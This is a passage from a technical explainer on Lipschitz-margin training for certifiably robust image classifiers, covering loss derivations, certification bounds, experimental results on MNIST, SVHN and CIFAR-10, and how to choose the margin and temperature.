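∂ℓ/∂L = √2 · c · (1 − q_y)

The derivative for a non-target class is q_i, which is that class's exponential divided by the whole sum inside the logarithm. Since m appears in every exponential, the derivative with respect to m is the sum of all the non-target probabilities, or 1 − q_y. The last line follows because m = √2 · c · L.

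The gradient with respect to L therefore comes mostly from examples that the network does not yet classify safely. With two classes, 1 − q_y is 0.95 at a slack of −3, 0.5 at a slack of 0 and 0.047 at a slack of 3. An example that falls 3 short of the requirement therefore contributes about 20 times as much to this gradient as one that exceeds it by 3.

For each example, lowering L by one unit also reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the target's logit by √2 · c, or 0.28 when c = 0.2. The same ratio applies in the certificate condition, so a weight update that lowers L but shrinks the margin reduces the loss when it helps the example meet that condition at c.

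Singla and colleagues observe that ordinary cross-entropy stops enlarging the margin once the loss is small. Adding m to the non-target logits delays this point but does not remove it. In the two-class case, the derivative of the loss drops below 0.1 at a margin of 2.2 with ordinary cross-entropy, and at m + 2.2 with the addition.

The added margin also changes how scaling up the logits affects the loss. Doubling them now doubles both M and m, and therefore the slack. With two classes, this still lowers the loss on examples with positive slack, which have reached the target radius, but raises it on examples with negative slack, which have not.

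### Comparison with a fixed spectral penalty

A simpler way to keep L down is to add a penalty on the layers' norms to an ordinary loss. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, proposed this to improve accuracy on new data. In the notation of Luo and colleagues, training minimizes

task loss + (λ/2) Σ_k σ_k²

where σ_k is the spectral norm of layer k and λ is a fixed number. The derivative of the penalty with respect to σ_k is λσ_k, whatever the network does with the training examples. Even if every example had an ample certified radius, the penalty would go on pulling the norms down at full strength.

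In Lipschitz-margin training, suppose L is the product of the σ_k. The corresponding derivative, averaged over a batch, is

(average of 1 − q_y) · m / σ_k

This pressure fades as more examples meet the requirement, and it returns if they stop meeting it.

The two methods also treat the layers differently. Suppose two layers have norms of 3 and 0.5, so that L = 1.5. Shrinking either norm by 1% lowers L, and therefore m, by 1%. The spectral penalty squares the norms, so it falls 36 times as much when the first norm shrinks by 1% as when the second does. It would also fall if both norms moved to about 1.22, although L would not change. The penalty can therefore lead training to even out the norms, which does not improve a certificate based on their product.

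Unlike λ, c is a distance in input space. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a comparison network with the spectral penalty and set λ to 0.01, but that value does not indicate what radius to expect.

One weakness of Lipschitz-margin training is that its effectiveness depends on the quality of the Lipschitz bound, as Luo and colleagues note. If the bound L is three times the network's true constant, the loss requires three times the margin that the target radius needs.

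### What a low loss proves

The loss is an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do within the target radius. Let δ be any perturbation of length at most c. By the argument behind the basic certificate, no rival's logit can gain more than √2 · L · c on the target's, and this is exactly m. Hence

z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ≤ z_i(x) − z_y(x) + m

The ordinary cross-entropy at x + δ is log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ))), which increases with each of these differences. Replacing every difference by its upper limit gives ℓ, so

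cross-entropy at x + δ ≤ ℓ(x) for every δ of length at most c

Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs found by an attack, gives no such limit. Brau and colleagues point out that it minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss, because the attack may miss the most damaging perturbation.

The inequality also means that Lipschitz-margin training minimizes a tighter upper bound on the adversarial loss than the one behind Parseval networks, which is the clean loss plus √2 · L · ε. When ε = c, the second term equals m. Adding m to the non-target logits raises the loss by less than m, because ∂ℓ/∂m is always below 1.

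Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved a result of the same form for perturbations measured in the maximum norm. They construct a convex set containing all the logit vectors that a perturbation can produce, and use it to bound how far each rival logit can gain on the target. The loss at the worst-case logits given by these bounds is at least the worst loss in the neighbourhood. Their proof requires a loss that, like cross-entropy, is monotone and does not change when the same number is added to every logit.

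Wong and Kolter's bounds are tailored to each input, but training their MNIST classifier took between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. Lipschitz-margin training replaces all these bounds with the single number m. This takes less computation but is less precise when there are more than two classes, because one perturbation cannot make every non-target logit gain the full m on the target logit. If nine non-target logits are tied, the most they can all gain at once is 1.05 · L · c, whereas the loss adds 1.41 · L · c to each.

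#### The log 2 threshold

A loss of at most log 2, or about 0.693, proves that the example has a certified radius of at least c. If ℓ ≤ log 2, the sum of exponentials in the loss is at most 1. Every exponential is positive, so each one is also at most 1, which means that

z_i − z_y + m ≤ 0 for every non-target class i

This is the condition the basic certificate requires. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding fact for ordinary cross-entropy, which is at least log 2 on every misclassified example. A loss below log 2 therefore guarantees that an example is classified correctly, and adding m to the non-target logits makes the same threshold guarantee that it is certified.

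Other values of the loss also carry information about the radius. The runner-up's exponential, exp(m − M), cannot exceed the whole sum, which is e^ℓ − 1. Solving for M and dividing by √2 · L gives

certified radius ≥ c − log(e^ℓ − 1) / (√2 · L)

At ℓ = log 2 the second term is zero. When ℓ is below log 2, the logarithm is negative, so the guaranteed radius exceeds c. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* uses a simpler relation of this kind, in which the negative of the ordinary cross-entropy is a lower bound on the logit margin.

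#### From single examples to a whole sample

Call an example uncertified if the network misclassifies it or if its certified radius is below c. Every uncertified example has a loss above log 2, and no example has a negative loss. If a share s of a sample is uncertified, the mean loss is therefore at least s · log 2, and so

uncertified share ≤ mean loss / log 2

A mean loss of 0.1 limits the uncertified share to 14%, and 0.3 limits it to 43%. Once the mean loss reaches 0.693, the inequality gives no information.

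*MACER* (2020), a training method for randomized smoothing, includes a "surrogate condition" among its requirements for a training loss. The condition is that the loss must be an upper bound on the error that training is meant to reduce. The loss ℓ, divided by log 2, satisfies this condition for certified error at radius c.

The inequality is useful mainly for training. Gradient descent can minimize the mean loss, which is smooth almost everywhere, and this lowers the upper bound on the number of uncertified examples. Minimizing that number directly doesn't work because it changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no direction. The inequality has little use for measurement, since counting the uncertified examples takes as little computation as averaging their losses.

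### A worked example

Suppose a network with L = 1.5 outputs a logit of 2.0 for the target class and logits of 1.2 and 0.3 for two other classes. With c = 0.2, the margin is m = √2 · 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.424, and adding it raises the non-target logits to 1.624 and 0.724.

The ordinary cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−0.8) + e^(−1.7)) = 0.490. Adding the margin multiplies both exponentials by e^0.424 = 1.528 and raises the loss to 0.676. This is below 0.693, so the example must have a certified radius of at least 0.2. Computing the radius directly gives 0.8 / (√2 · 1.5) = 0.377.

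The inequality guarantees a radius of only 0.216 from the loss alone. This is smaller than the certified radius because the loss sums the exponentials for both non-target classes, while the certificate depends only on the class with the larger logit.

The training loss gives a tighter upper bound on the adversarial loss than the Parseval argument does. If the logit vector can move by at most 1.5 · 0.2 = 0.3, the cross-entropy can rise to at most about 0.654, slightly below the training loss of 0.676. The Parseval argument would give a bound of 0.490 + 0.424 = 0.914.

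After the addition, the target's probability is 0.509, so 1 − q_y = 0.491. The derivative of the loss with respect to L is 0.283 · 0.491 = 0.139. Lowering L from 1.5 to 1.4 without changing the logits would reduce the loss by about 0.014, while raising the target's logit by 0.1 would reduce it by about 0.049.

Changing c while leaving the network alone gives the following values.

| Target radius c | Added margin m | Loss | 1 − q_y | Loss at most log 2? | Certified at c? |
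|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.387 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.424 | 0.676 | 0.491 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.636 | 0.786 | 0.544 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.849 | 0.907 | 0.596 | No | No |

### Where the guarantee stops

At c = 0.3, the example is certified even though its loss is above log 2. A loss below log 2 is sufficient for certification, but it is necessary only when there are two classes, because the sum then has a single term.

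With many classes, the difference can be large. If every non-target logit is exactly m below the target logit, every exponential equals 1 and the loss is log N, where N is the number of classes. A certified example can therefore have a loss of 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet. With nine equal non-target logits, the target logit would have to exceed them by m + 2.20 to bring the loss down to log 2. When L = 1, the additional 2.20 corresponds to an extra radius of 1.55, far larger than the usual test radii.

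A lower mean loss also does not guarantee that more examples are certified. Suppose one two-class network has a slack of 0.1 on every example. It certifies all of them with a mean loss of 0.644. Another network has a slack of 5 on 80% of the examples and −0.5 on the rest. Its mean loss is 0.200, but it leaves a fifth of the examples uncertified. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as classification error only if it is a positive multiple of that error plus an offset that depends on the label alone. Cross-entropy does not have this form, with or without an added margin.

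Tsuzuku and colleagues interpret their method as maximizing the number of training points with a certified radius above c, as long as the original training procedure maximizes the number of correctly classified points. Cross-entropy training does not strictly do that. It minimizes an upper bound on the number of errors, so with the added margin it minimizes an upper bound on the number of training points without a certified radius above c.

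All of these proofs also need a valid L. If the network's true constant is L but training uses a smaller estimate L̂, a loss of at most log 2 guarantees a radius of only c · L̂ / L. An estimate 10% too low reduces the guaranteed radius by 10%.

The bound on the uncertified share applies to the examples whose losses were averaged, so a low training loss limits the share of training images without a certificate but does not by itself limit that share among new images. The average loss over all possible inputs is impossible to compute because their distribution is unknown, as *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes. Any claim about this average requires either a generalization bound, which limits it with high probability, or a test on fresh labelled data. A certificate for a single new image, however, holds whether or not the image resembles the training data.

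### Adding the margin to the runner-up alone

The basic certificate depends only on the runner-up, yet the loss raises every rival. Ono, Takahashi and Kakizaki (2018), in *Lightweight Lipschitz Margin Training for Certified Defense against Adversarial Examples*, changed this step. Their method, LC-LMT, finds the non-target class v with the largest logit and adds m to that logit only. Everything else in the training step stays the same. The loss becomes

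log(1 + exp(z_v − z_y + m) + Σ_{i≠y,v} exp(z_i − z_y))

Ono and colleagues argue that the original method regularizes too strongly when c or L is large. Adding the margin to every non-target logit can move the target from the highest rank to the lowest, and softmax then pushes its probability towards zero. Adding it only to the largest non-target logit lowers the target by at most one rank. They leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

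The derivatives support part of this argument. In LC-LMT, the derivative with respect to m is q_v, the runner-up's probability alone. When ten classes are tied, as they roughly are at the start of training, and m = 0.5, the derivative is 0.15 for LC-LMT and 0.94 for the original method, so the pressure on L is about six times weaker in LC-LMT. With m = 5, the values are 0.94 and 0.999. LC-LMT therefore relieves the pressure on L mainly when the added margin is moderate.

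The log 2 threshold still holds for LC-LMT. If the loss is at most log 2, the largest non-target logit is at least m below the target logit, so the others are too. The limit on the uncertified share holds for the same reason, and it is tighter because the LC-LMT loss is never larger than the original loss for the same logits.

However, the LC-LMT loss is no longer an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Take a network that returns its three inputs unchanged as logits, so that L = 1, and let the input be (1, 0, 0) with the first class as the target. For c = 0.5, the LC-LMT loss is 0.749, but a perturbation of length 0.5 that lowers the target logit and raises the other two can increase the ordinary cross-entropy to 0.858. The original loss is 0.913, which is still above that value.

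Ono and colleagues tested the change on MNIST with a four-layer fully connected network that had 100 units in each hidden layer. With c = 1, the average margin under LC-LMT met the average requirement from the fifth pass through the data. The original method took until about the 35th pass, and its loss did not fall during the first 30.

They then tested networks trained for 100 passes against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small perturbations that change the prediction. The original method gave good accuracy with c = 0.2 but failed to produce a working classifier with c = 0.5. LC-LMT could train with larger values of c and reached over 90% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With c = 2 and c = 10, its networks remained usable but did not achieve the robustness those settings specify.

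The results on speed are weaker evidence than they look. A few examples with very large margins can make the average margin meet the requirement even when many examples do not. A network that gives every class the same logit for every input would also meet it, because its margin and its L are both zero. Ono and colleagues report accuracy under attack but no certified accuracy. Their listing of the original algorithm omits the two stabilizing steps that Tsuzuku and colleagues used. If the experiments also omitted these steps, that may explain some of the original method's slow start.

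Ono and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With c = 0.2, LC-LMT classified 93.6% of clean test images correctly, compared with 78.5% for the original method. With c = 1, the figures were 91.2% and 70.0%. A network trained without any robustness method reached 97.5%. Under attack, LC-LMT was more accurate for perturbations shorter than about 0.7, and the original method was slightly more accurate for longer ones. This pattern is consistent with LC-LMT's weaker pressure on L, which makes it easier for the network to fit the data but may also make it more sensitive to large perturbations.

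## What the first experiments found

Tsuzuku and colleagues tested Lipschitz-margin training on two networks. They used a small one to measure how much the certified radii grew and how close they came to the distances at which an attack succeeded. They used a larger one to compare the method with Parseval training, a spectral penalty and weight decay.

### A small network on MNIST

The small network came from Wong and Kolter, who had trained it on MNIST. It has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, then two fully connected layers with 100 and 10 outputs, with a ReLU after every layer except the last. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained it for 20 passes through the data, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 50 images. They set the target radius to c = 1. They describe the settings as Wong and Kolter's, though Wong and Kolter's published run lasted 100 passes.

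Under the pairwise certificate, the median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after Lipschitz-margin training, about 85 times as large.

A radius of 0.012 covers a change of three brightness levels (out of 255) in one pixel, or of one level in each of nine pixels. A radius of 1.02 covers any change to a single pixel, because the largest such change, from black to white, has length 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues could therefore rule out every one-pixel attack on more than half of the test images. The median is just above c, so about half of the test images reached the radius set in the loss. The researchers do not report the network's accuracy, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, was lost in achieving the larger radii.

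Their training loss differed slightly from the basic one. To add the margin only on correctly classified examples, they multiplied m by

α = M / m, cut off below at 0 and above at 1

A misclassified example has α = 0, so it receives the ordinary cross-entropy loss and does not push L down. If the example is classified correctly but its margin M is less than m, the addition αm equals M, which raises the runner-up logit to the target's. The full m applies only when M is at least m. A loss below log 2 still guarantees a certified radius of at least c, because the loss cannot fall below log 2 while α is less than 1.

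### How much of the gain came from a tighter bound

A small certified radius can mean that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose. To separate the two, Tsuzuku and colleagues compared four lengths for each image:

M / L ≤ M / L_global ≤ M / L_local ≤ length of the smallest adversarial perturbation

L is the computed bound, L_global is the network's true Lipschitz constant, and L_local is its Lipschitz constant near the image. The formula leaves out the factor of √2, which the pairwise certificate includes in its bounds. Dividing each length by the one before it shows how much the certificate loses at that step.

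| Where the certificate loses | Ordinary training | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|
| The computed bound exceeds the true constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| The true constant exceeds the constant near the image | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| The attack needs a longer perturbation than the local constant implies | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, most of the looseness came from the computed bound, which was about 40 times the estimated Lipschitz constant. Computing an exact local constant for every image would have removed that part of the looseness but left a factor of 1.82.

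The ratios for the ordinary network multiply to 82, which agrees with its median successful perturbation of 0.97 and median certified radius of 0.012. For the margin-trained network, the median ratio between the perturbation found and the certified radius was 1.72. Its certified radius was 1.02, so the typical successful perturbation was near 1.75, about 1.8 times as long as for the ordinary network. The certified radius grew 85-fold, so the remaining factor of roughly 47 must have come from the tighter certificate.

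One would expect a loss that contains L to tighten the bound. Adversarial training did not have this effect. When Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a network on perturbations from a 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack, the loss at the last step rose to more than 2.4.

Wong and Kolter had seen a similar tightening with their own, more elaborate bound. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.1 in the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. On an ordinary MNIST network, an attack caused errors on 81.7% of test images, but the bound could not certify any of the rest. On a network trained with the bound in the loss, the attack caused errors on 4.1% of the images, and the bound certified all but 5.8%.

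#### Why the ratios are estimates

The true constants L_global and L_local are too hard to compute, so Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated them by searching for large gradients. They added random noise with a typical length of 1 to an image, measured the length of the gradient at that point, and repeated this 100 times. They used the greatest length as the estimate of L_local for that image, and the largest L_local over all the images as the estimate of L_global.

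A hundred random points in 784 dimensions can easily miss the steepest slope, so both estimates are probably too low. Underestimating L_global makes the computed bound look looser than it is, so the true value may be smaller than 39.9. The last ratio could be wrong in either direction, because underestimating L_local lowers it, but the attack, DeepFool, may miss the shortest adversarial perturbation, which raises it.

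The overall ratio of 1.72 does not depend on the gradient search. It compares a certified radius with a perturbation that changes the prediction, so if the computed bound is valid, the true distance was typically at most about 1.72 times the certified radius.

### Perturbations in the maximum norm

Tsuzuku and colleagues concede that their result is worse than Wong and Kolter's in the maximum norm. Changing all 784 pixels by t gives a perturbation of l2 length 28t, so a certified radius of 1.02 guarantees that the prediction stays the same only for changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. With the same architecture, Wong and Kolter certified more than 94% of test images against changes of 0.1 per pixel.

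The conversion is just as unfavourable in the other direction. A guarantee for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel gives an l2 radius of only 0.1, because an l2 perturbation can change a single pixel by its full length. Each method therefore does better in the norm it was designed for. The radius of 1.02 holds for about half of the images, while Wong and Kolter's guarantee holds for 94%.

Tsuzuku and colleagues add that Wong and Kolter's earlier method applies to fewer kinds of network and takes far more computation. Wong and Kolter needed about five hours on one GPU to train this small network.

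### A residual network on SVHN

Tsuzuku and colleagues ran the larger test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using a 16-layer wide residual network with four times the usual number of channels. As far as they knew, it was the largest network anyone had tried to certify.

The researchers trained four versions of the network for 160 passes through the training data, in batches of 128 images. The first used weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The second used Parseval training, which pushes each layer's singular values towards 1, with β = 0.0001. The third used the spectral penalty with λ = 0.01, and the fourth used Lipschitz-margin training with c = 0.01 and no weight decay. The researchers then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack and measured how many test images each network still classified correctly at three limits on the perturbation's length.

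| Perturbation length | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral penalty | Parseval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Up to 0.2 | 86.9% | 72.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Up to 0.5 | 55.1% | 21.0% | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Up to 1.0 | 17.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Lipschitz-margin training more than doubled the error rate on clean images, from 1.7% to 3.6%. Under attack, it was the most accurate method at every perturbation length, and at length 0.5 it led the next best method by 34 percentage points. The other three networks performed almost alike. The Parseval network, which constrains the weights, was slightly less robust than the one with plain weight decay.

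The certified radii were much smaller than these perturbations. With c = 0.01, the median was just above 0.029, nearly three times the target but only enough to cover a change of seven levels in one colour value. Tsuzuku and colleagues could not certify comparable radii for the other three networks. They attribute the difference to their method enlarging the margins and including batch normalization in L, whereas in the other networks batch normalization cancels the constraint on the weights.

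They then tried for larger radii by raising c to 0.1 and changing how the network shrinks its images. The original network used 1-by-1 convolutions that move two pixels at a time, so they read only one position in four. The new network averages each 2-by-2 block before a 1-by-1 convolution. By the pooling rule, averaging four values has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so for the same weights the change halves the bound on that part of the network.

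The median certified radius rose above 0.08, enough to cover a change of one level in each of 400 colour values. Accuracy fell to 86%. Because c and the architecture changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the attack here was fairly weak. Tsuzuku and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations from a single starting point. Restarting from several random points could have found shorter perturbations and lowered any of the figures. A weak attack can also make one training method look more robust than another if it gets stuck more often on networks trained with that method.

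The certificates cannot show whether the attack missed perturbations that would have fooled the network, because the certified radii are much smaller than the lengths in the table. The margin-trained network withstood the attack on 55% of images at length 0.5, so the median perturbation the attack needed to fool it was longer than 0.5. That length is about 17 times the median certified radius, compared with a ratio of 1.72 on the small network. The attack may have missed many shorter perturbations, or the bound may be much looser for this network. A looser bound would be unsurprising in a deep residual network, where the addition rule overestimates the Lipschitz constants of successive blocks.

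The table shows that Lipschitz-margin training beat the Parseval and spectral-penalty networks as tested, but not that the added margin was responsible. Tsuzuku and colleagues controlled batch normalization in their own method and left it unconstrained in the other two, so the methods differed in more than the margin. Training a network with a penalty on the full bound L, including batch normalization, but with no added margin would have separated the two effects.

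One reviewer of Tsuzuku and colleagues' NeurIPS paper also found the experiments unconvincing because they included too few comparisons with existing methods.

### Later tests by other researchers

In the original experiments, clean accuracy on SVHN fell from 96.4% at c = 0.01 to 86% at c = 0.1. Ono and colleagues found even lower accuracy at c = 0.2 and c = 1. The runs also differ in other ways, so the figures indicate only a trend.

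The classifiers' accuracy on the training images was 50.0% for c = 0.2 and 33.5% for c = 1, strangely far below their accuracy on the test images. This may be because training accuracy was measured after adding the margin to the logits, so that a correct prediction with too small a margin counted as an error.

The 2018 experiments gave median radii but no certified accuracy at a fixed radius. Lee, Lee and Park (2020) measured this in *Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound*, apparently for MNIST at a radius of 1.58. Their network trained with Lipschitz-margin training classified 86.5% of clean images correctly and 53.6% under a gradient attack. Its certified accuracy was 40.6%, so 13% of the images withstood the attack but had no certificate.

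Lee and colleagues' own method reached 92.5% accuracy on clean images, 66.2% under attack and 48.2% certified. It starts from the same Lipschitz bound but also computes, for each image, a range for every unit in every layer, and rules out logits that would require a unit to take a value outside its range. They argue that a single global constant overestimates how far the logits can move near a particular image, so the training loss requires a larger margin than necessary. This limits the functions the network can learn and reduces its accuracy.

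## Choosing the size of the margin

The target radius c is a distance in input space, so a sensible first value is the radius that the certificate must cover. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe c as easy to interpret and tune, because a larger value makes the trained network less sensitive to changes in its input.

The radius must be in the same units as the network's inputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues scaled their inputs to run from 0 to 1. If preprocessing then divides the colour values by 0.25, every distance becomes four times as large, and a radius of 36/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.56.

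### From ordinary training to a constant function

When c = 0, the added margin is zero and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that a constant function becomes an optimal solution when c is extremely large. Such a function is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier, because it gives the same output for every input. They see their method as interpolating between these two extremes.

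The constant function wins because the added margin, √2 · c · L, shrinks with L. In a two-class network, multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by s also multiplies the slack, M − m, by s. Suppose that at s = 1 a share p of the examples has a slack of 1 and the rest have a slack of −1. The mean loss is then

p · log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^s)

For p above 1/2, it is lowest at s = log(p / (1 − p)).

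| Share of examples with positive slack | Best scale s | Mean loss at that scale |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 |
| 50% or less | 0 | 0.693 |

Raising c lowers the slack of every example. Once the negative slacks outweigh the positive ones, the best scale for the logits is zero, which makes them all equal.

A similar argument covers any number of classes N. Let A be the target's average lead over the non-target classes, taken over all examples. Because the loss is a convex function of these leads,

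mean loss ≥ log N + (1 − 1/N) · (√2 · c · L − A)

A network that gives every class the same logit has L = 0 and a loss of log N, so another network can do better only if A exceeds √2 · c · L. If every class has the same number of examples, A cannot exceed a fixed multiple of L, and that multiple depends on how widely the images are spread. Therefore, if c is large enough, no network can have a loss below log N.

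The argument fails when L is fixed at 1. The offset then stays the same however flat the network becomes, so flattening the network brings no benefit.

### Signs of a bad setting

If c is too large, clean accuracy falls and the training loss stays near that of a constant predictor. With a computed bound, a constant predictor's loss is log N, or 4.61 for CIFAR-100. The bound L and the logit margins also shrink towards zero together. A loss near log N does not by itself show that c is too large, since a certified example can have the same loss.

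A fixed margin m raises the constant predictor's loss from log N to log(1 + (N − 1)e^m), where N is the number of classes. For ten classes and m = 0.20, the loss rises from 2.30 to 2.48.

Larger certified radii normally come with some loss of clean accuracy, as in the SVHN runs with c = 0.01 and c = 0.1. The value of c is too large only if certified accuracy at the required radius also falls.

If c is too small, clean accuracy looks good but certified accuracy drops quickly as the radius grows. Measuring certified accuracy at several radii shows this drop and takes almost no extra computation, because each image's certified radius can be computed once and compared with all of them.

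A radius that suits ten classes may be too large for a thousand. Two images with different labels cannot both have a certified radius of c if they are less than 2c apart, because a point between them would need both labels. Hu and colleagues suggest that this separation is harder to achieve with more classes. When they trained LiResNets at radius 1 on subsets of ImageNet, going from 100 classes to all 1,000 reduced both clean and certified accuracy by 30%, while an ordinarily trained network lost 10%.

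### Raising the radius during training

Tsuzuku and colleagues start with a small c and increase it linearly to its full value over the first five passes through the data, because they had found that strong regularization at the start could make training unstable. They borrowed the idea from schedules that raise the learning rate in the same way.

The gradient may explain the instability. For each example, the derivative of the loss with respect to L is √2 · c · (1 − q_y), where q_y is the target's probability after the margin is added. Before the network has learned to separate the classes, 1 − q_y is usually close to 1, so with c = 1 the derivative can be near 1.41 from the first step. The easiest way to lower the loss may then be to shrink L, which also suppresses the differences between logits that the network needs to learn. Starting at c = 0.1 limits the derivative to 0.14.

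Hu and colleagues use a much longer schedule for LiResNet. If ε is the test radius, T the total number of passes and t the current pass, the training radius is

c(t) = (0.1 + 1.9 · min(2t/T, 1)) · ε

On the CIFAR datasets, training lasts 800 passes through the data, and the test radius is ε = 36/255. The training radius increases from 3.6/255 to 72/255, twice the test radius, over the first 400 passes, and it reaches the test radius after about 190. It then stays at 72/255 for the rest of training.

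*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) kept most of these settings but raised the maximum to 108/255 to report certified accuracy at that radius too. Its training radius is therefore three times the smallest test radius but no larger than the largest.

Training beyond the test radius makes sense because networks usually have smaller margins on new images than on the images they trained on. However, neither paper isolates the effect of the maximum radius, so a factor of two is a reasonable starting point but has not been shown to be best.

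Copying the schedule into the basic method is also risky, because LiResNet's loss reduces the margin for examples that cannot yet meet it. When Hu and colleagues tried a fixed margin instead, their networks underfitted unless they used a smaller training radius or weaker data augmentation (fewer random alterations to the training images). These changes could lead to overfitting, and the overall results were worse.

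The best network may depend on the radius. In their comparison with randomized smoothing, Hu and colleagues report 69.5% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 with 87.0% clean accuracy, and 35.1% certified accuracy at radius 1 with 68.1% clean accuracy. The clean accuracies differ, so these results must come from different networks.

### Why a 1-Lipschitz network needs a temperature

Softmax depends on the size of the differences between logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature t below 1 enlarges the differences and makes the probabilities more extreme, while a temperature above 1 makes them more even.

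With a computed bound, the network can set its own effective temperature. Multiplying the last layer by s changes the two-class loss to

log(1 + exp(s · (√2 · c · L − M)))

where L and M are the values before the change. A temperature of 1/s would have the same effect. The target radius is still c, because the required margin grows with the logits. In the two-class example above, the best effective temperature is 0.72 when 80% of the examples have positive slack and 2.5 when 60% do.

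A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its logits in this way. Its margin at an input is at most √2 times the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. If that point is 0.5 away, the margin is at most 0.71, so with two classes and a temperature of t = 1, the softmax probability of the predicted class cannot exceed 67%. Whoever trains the network therefore has to choose the temperature.

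Chiron and colleagues point out that dividing the logits by a temperature t multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant L by 1/t. A 1-Lipschitz network with t = 1/4 thus trains like a network with L = 4. Since rescaling a trained network's logits leaves its certified radii unchanged, the temperature affects certification only through training.

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows what happens at the extremes. It uses a parameter τ that multiplies the logits, so τ corresponds to 1/t. For a two-class network with a single output f(x) and labels y = ±1, the loss for small τ is approximately

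log 2 − τ · y · f(x) / 2

This is a straight line, so every example has the same influence on training, whether or not it already has a large margin. Training then maximizes the average margin, which favours robustness. With a large τ, the loss concentrates on misclassified examples and those near the boundary, and accuracy can approach that of unconstrained networks.

Researchers still set this parameter by hand. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies Lipschitz constraints to a network that locates objects in images, uses τ only in the classification part of the loss. A larger τ again improves accuracy but reduces robustness.

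#### Setting the temperature automatically

Chiron and colleagues propose an automatic method, LiST, which aims for good calibration, meaning that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. After each pass, LiST finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out data, then divides the permitted Lipschitz constant by T. This tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens it if the network is underconfident. The constant settled at the same level from four starting values. LiST then fixes the constant and adds the held-out data to the training set.

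In one experiment, networks trained with different Lipschitz constants were best calibrated near L = 32, but a network trained at L = 1 needed its logits multiplied by only about 1.85 to be calibrated. A single run at L = 1 therefore would not have been enough to find the best constant. The two factors can differ because changing the constraint changes what the network learns, including its accuracy.

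Good calibration and high certified accuracy at a chosen radius are different goals, though. In LiST, the user can vary the offset, and someone who needs the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 can choose the temperature more directly by measuring that accuracy on validation images.

### The offset loss and its ablation

Prach and Lampert train their 1-Lipschitz AOL networks with an offset u and a temperature t:

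ℓ = t · log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp((z_i − z_y + u) / t))

This is the cross-entropy loss after subtracting u from the target logit and dividing all the logits by t. Multiplying the result by t cancels the factor of 1/t that the division introduces into the gradient. An offset of u corresponds to a target certified radius of u/√2.

The defaults are u = √2 and t = 1/4. Prach and Lampert chose this temperature to keep the size of the gradient close to 1 for examples with a margin below 1/2. With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin is 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.5 at √2 and 0.09 at 2.

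The factor t also changes the usual reference values for the loss. If an example's loss is at most t · log 2, or 0.173 with the defaults, its certified radius is at least 1. A constant predictor has a loss of 1.96 on CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert tested five settings on CIFAR-10 with the smallest of their three networks.

| Offset u | Temperature t | Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
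|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| √2/4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2 | 1/4 | 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4√2 | 1 | 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16√2 | 4 | 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The network trained with a target radius of 1/16 has the best clean accuracy, but its margin is too small, so it loses almost all its certificates by a radius of 108/255. A target radius of 16 makes the margin too large, because the network trained with a target radius of 4 does better in every column. The network trained with 16 still classifies 48.2% of the images correctly, compared with 10% for a constant predictor.

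At every test radius, certified accuracy is highest with a target radius larger than the test radius. For example, certified accuracy at radius 1 is 22.2% with a target of 1 and 30.8% with a target of 4. However, the target radii tested are a factor of four apart, so the best value could differ considerably from any of them.

The gradient of the loss helps explain the pattern. With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin measures how strongly the loss pushes an example towards a larger margin.

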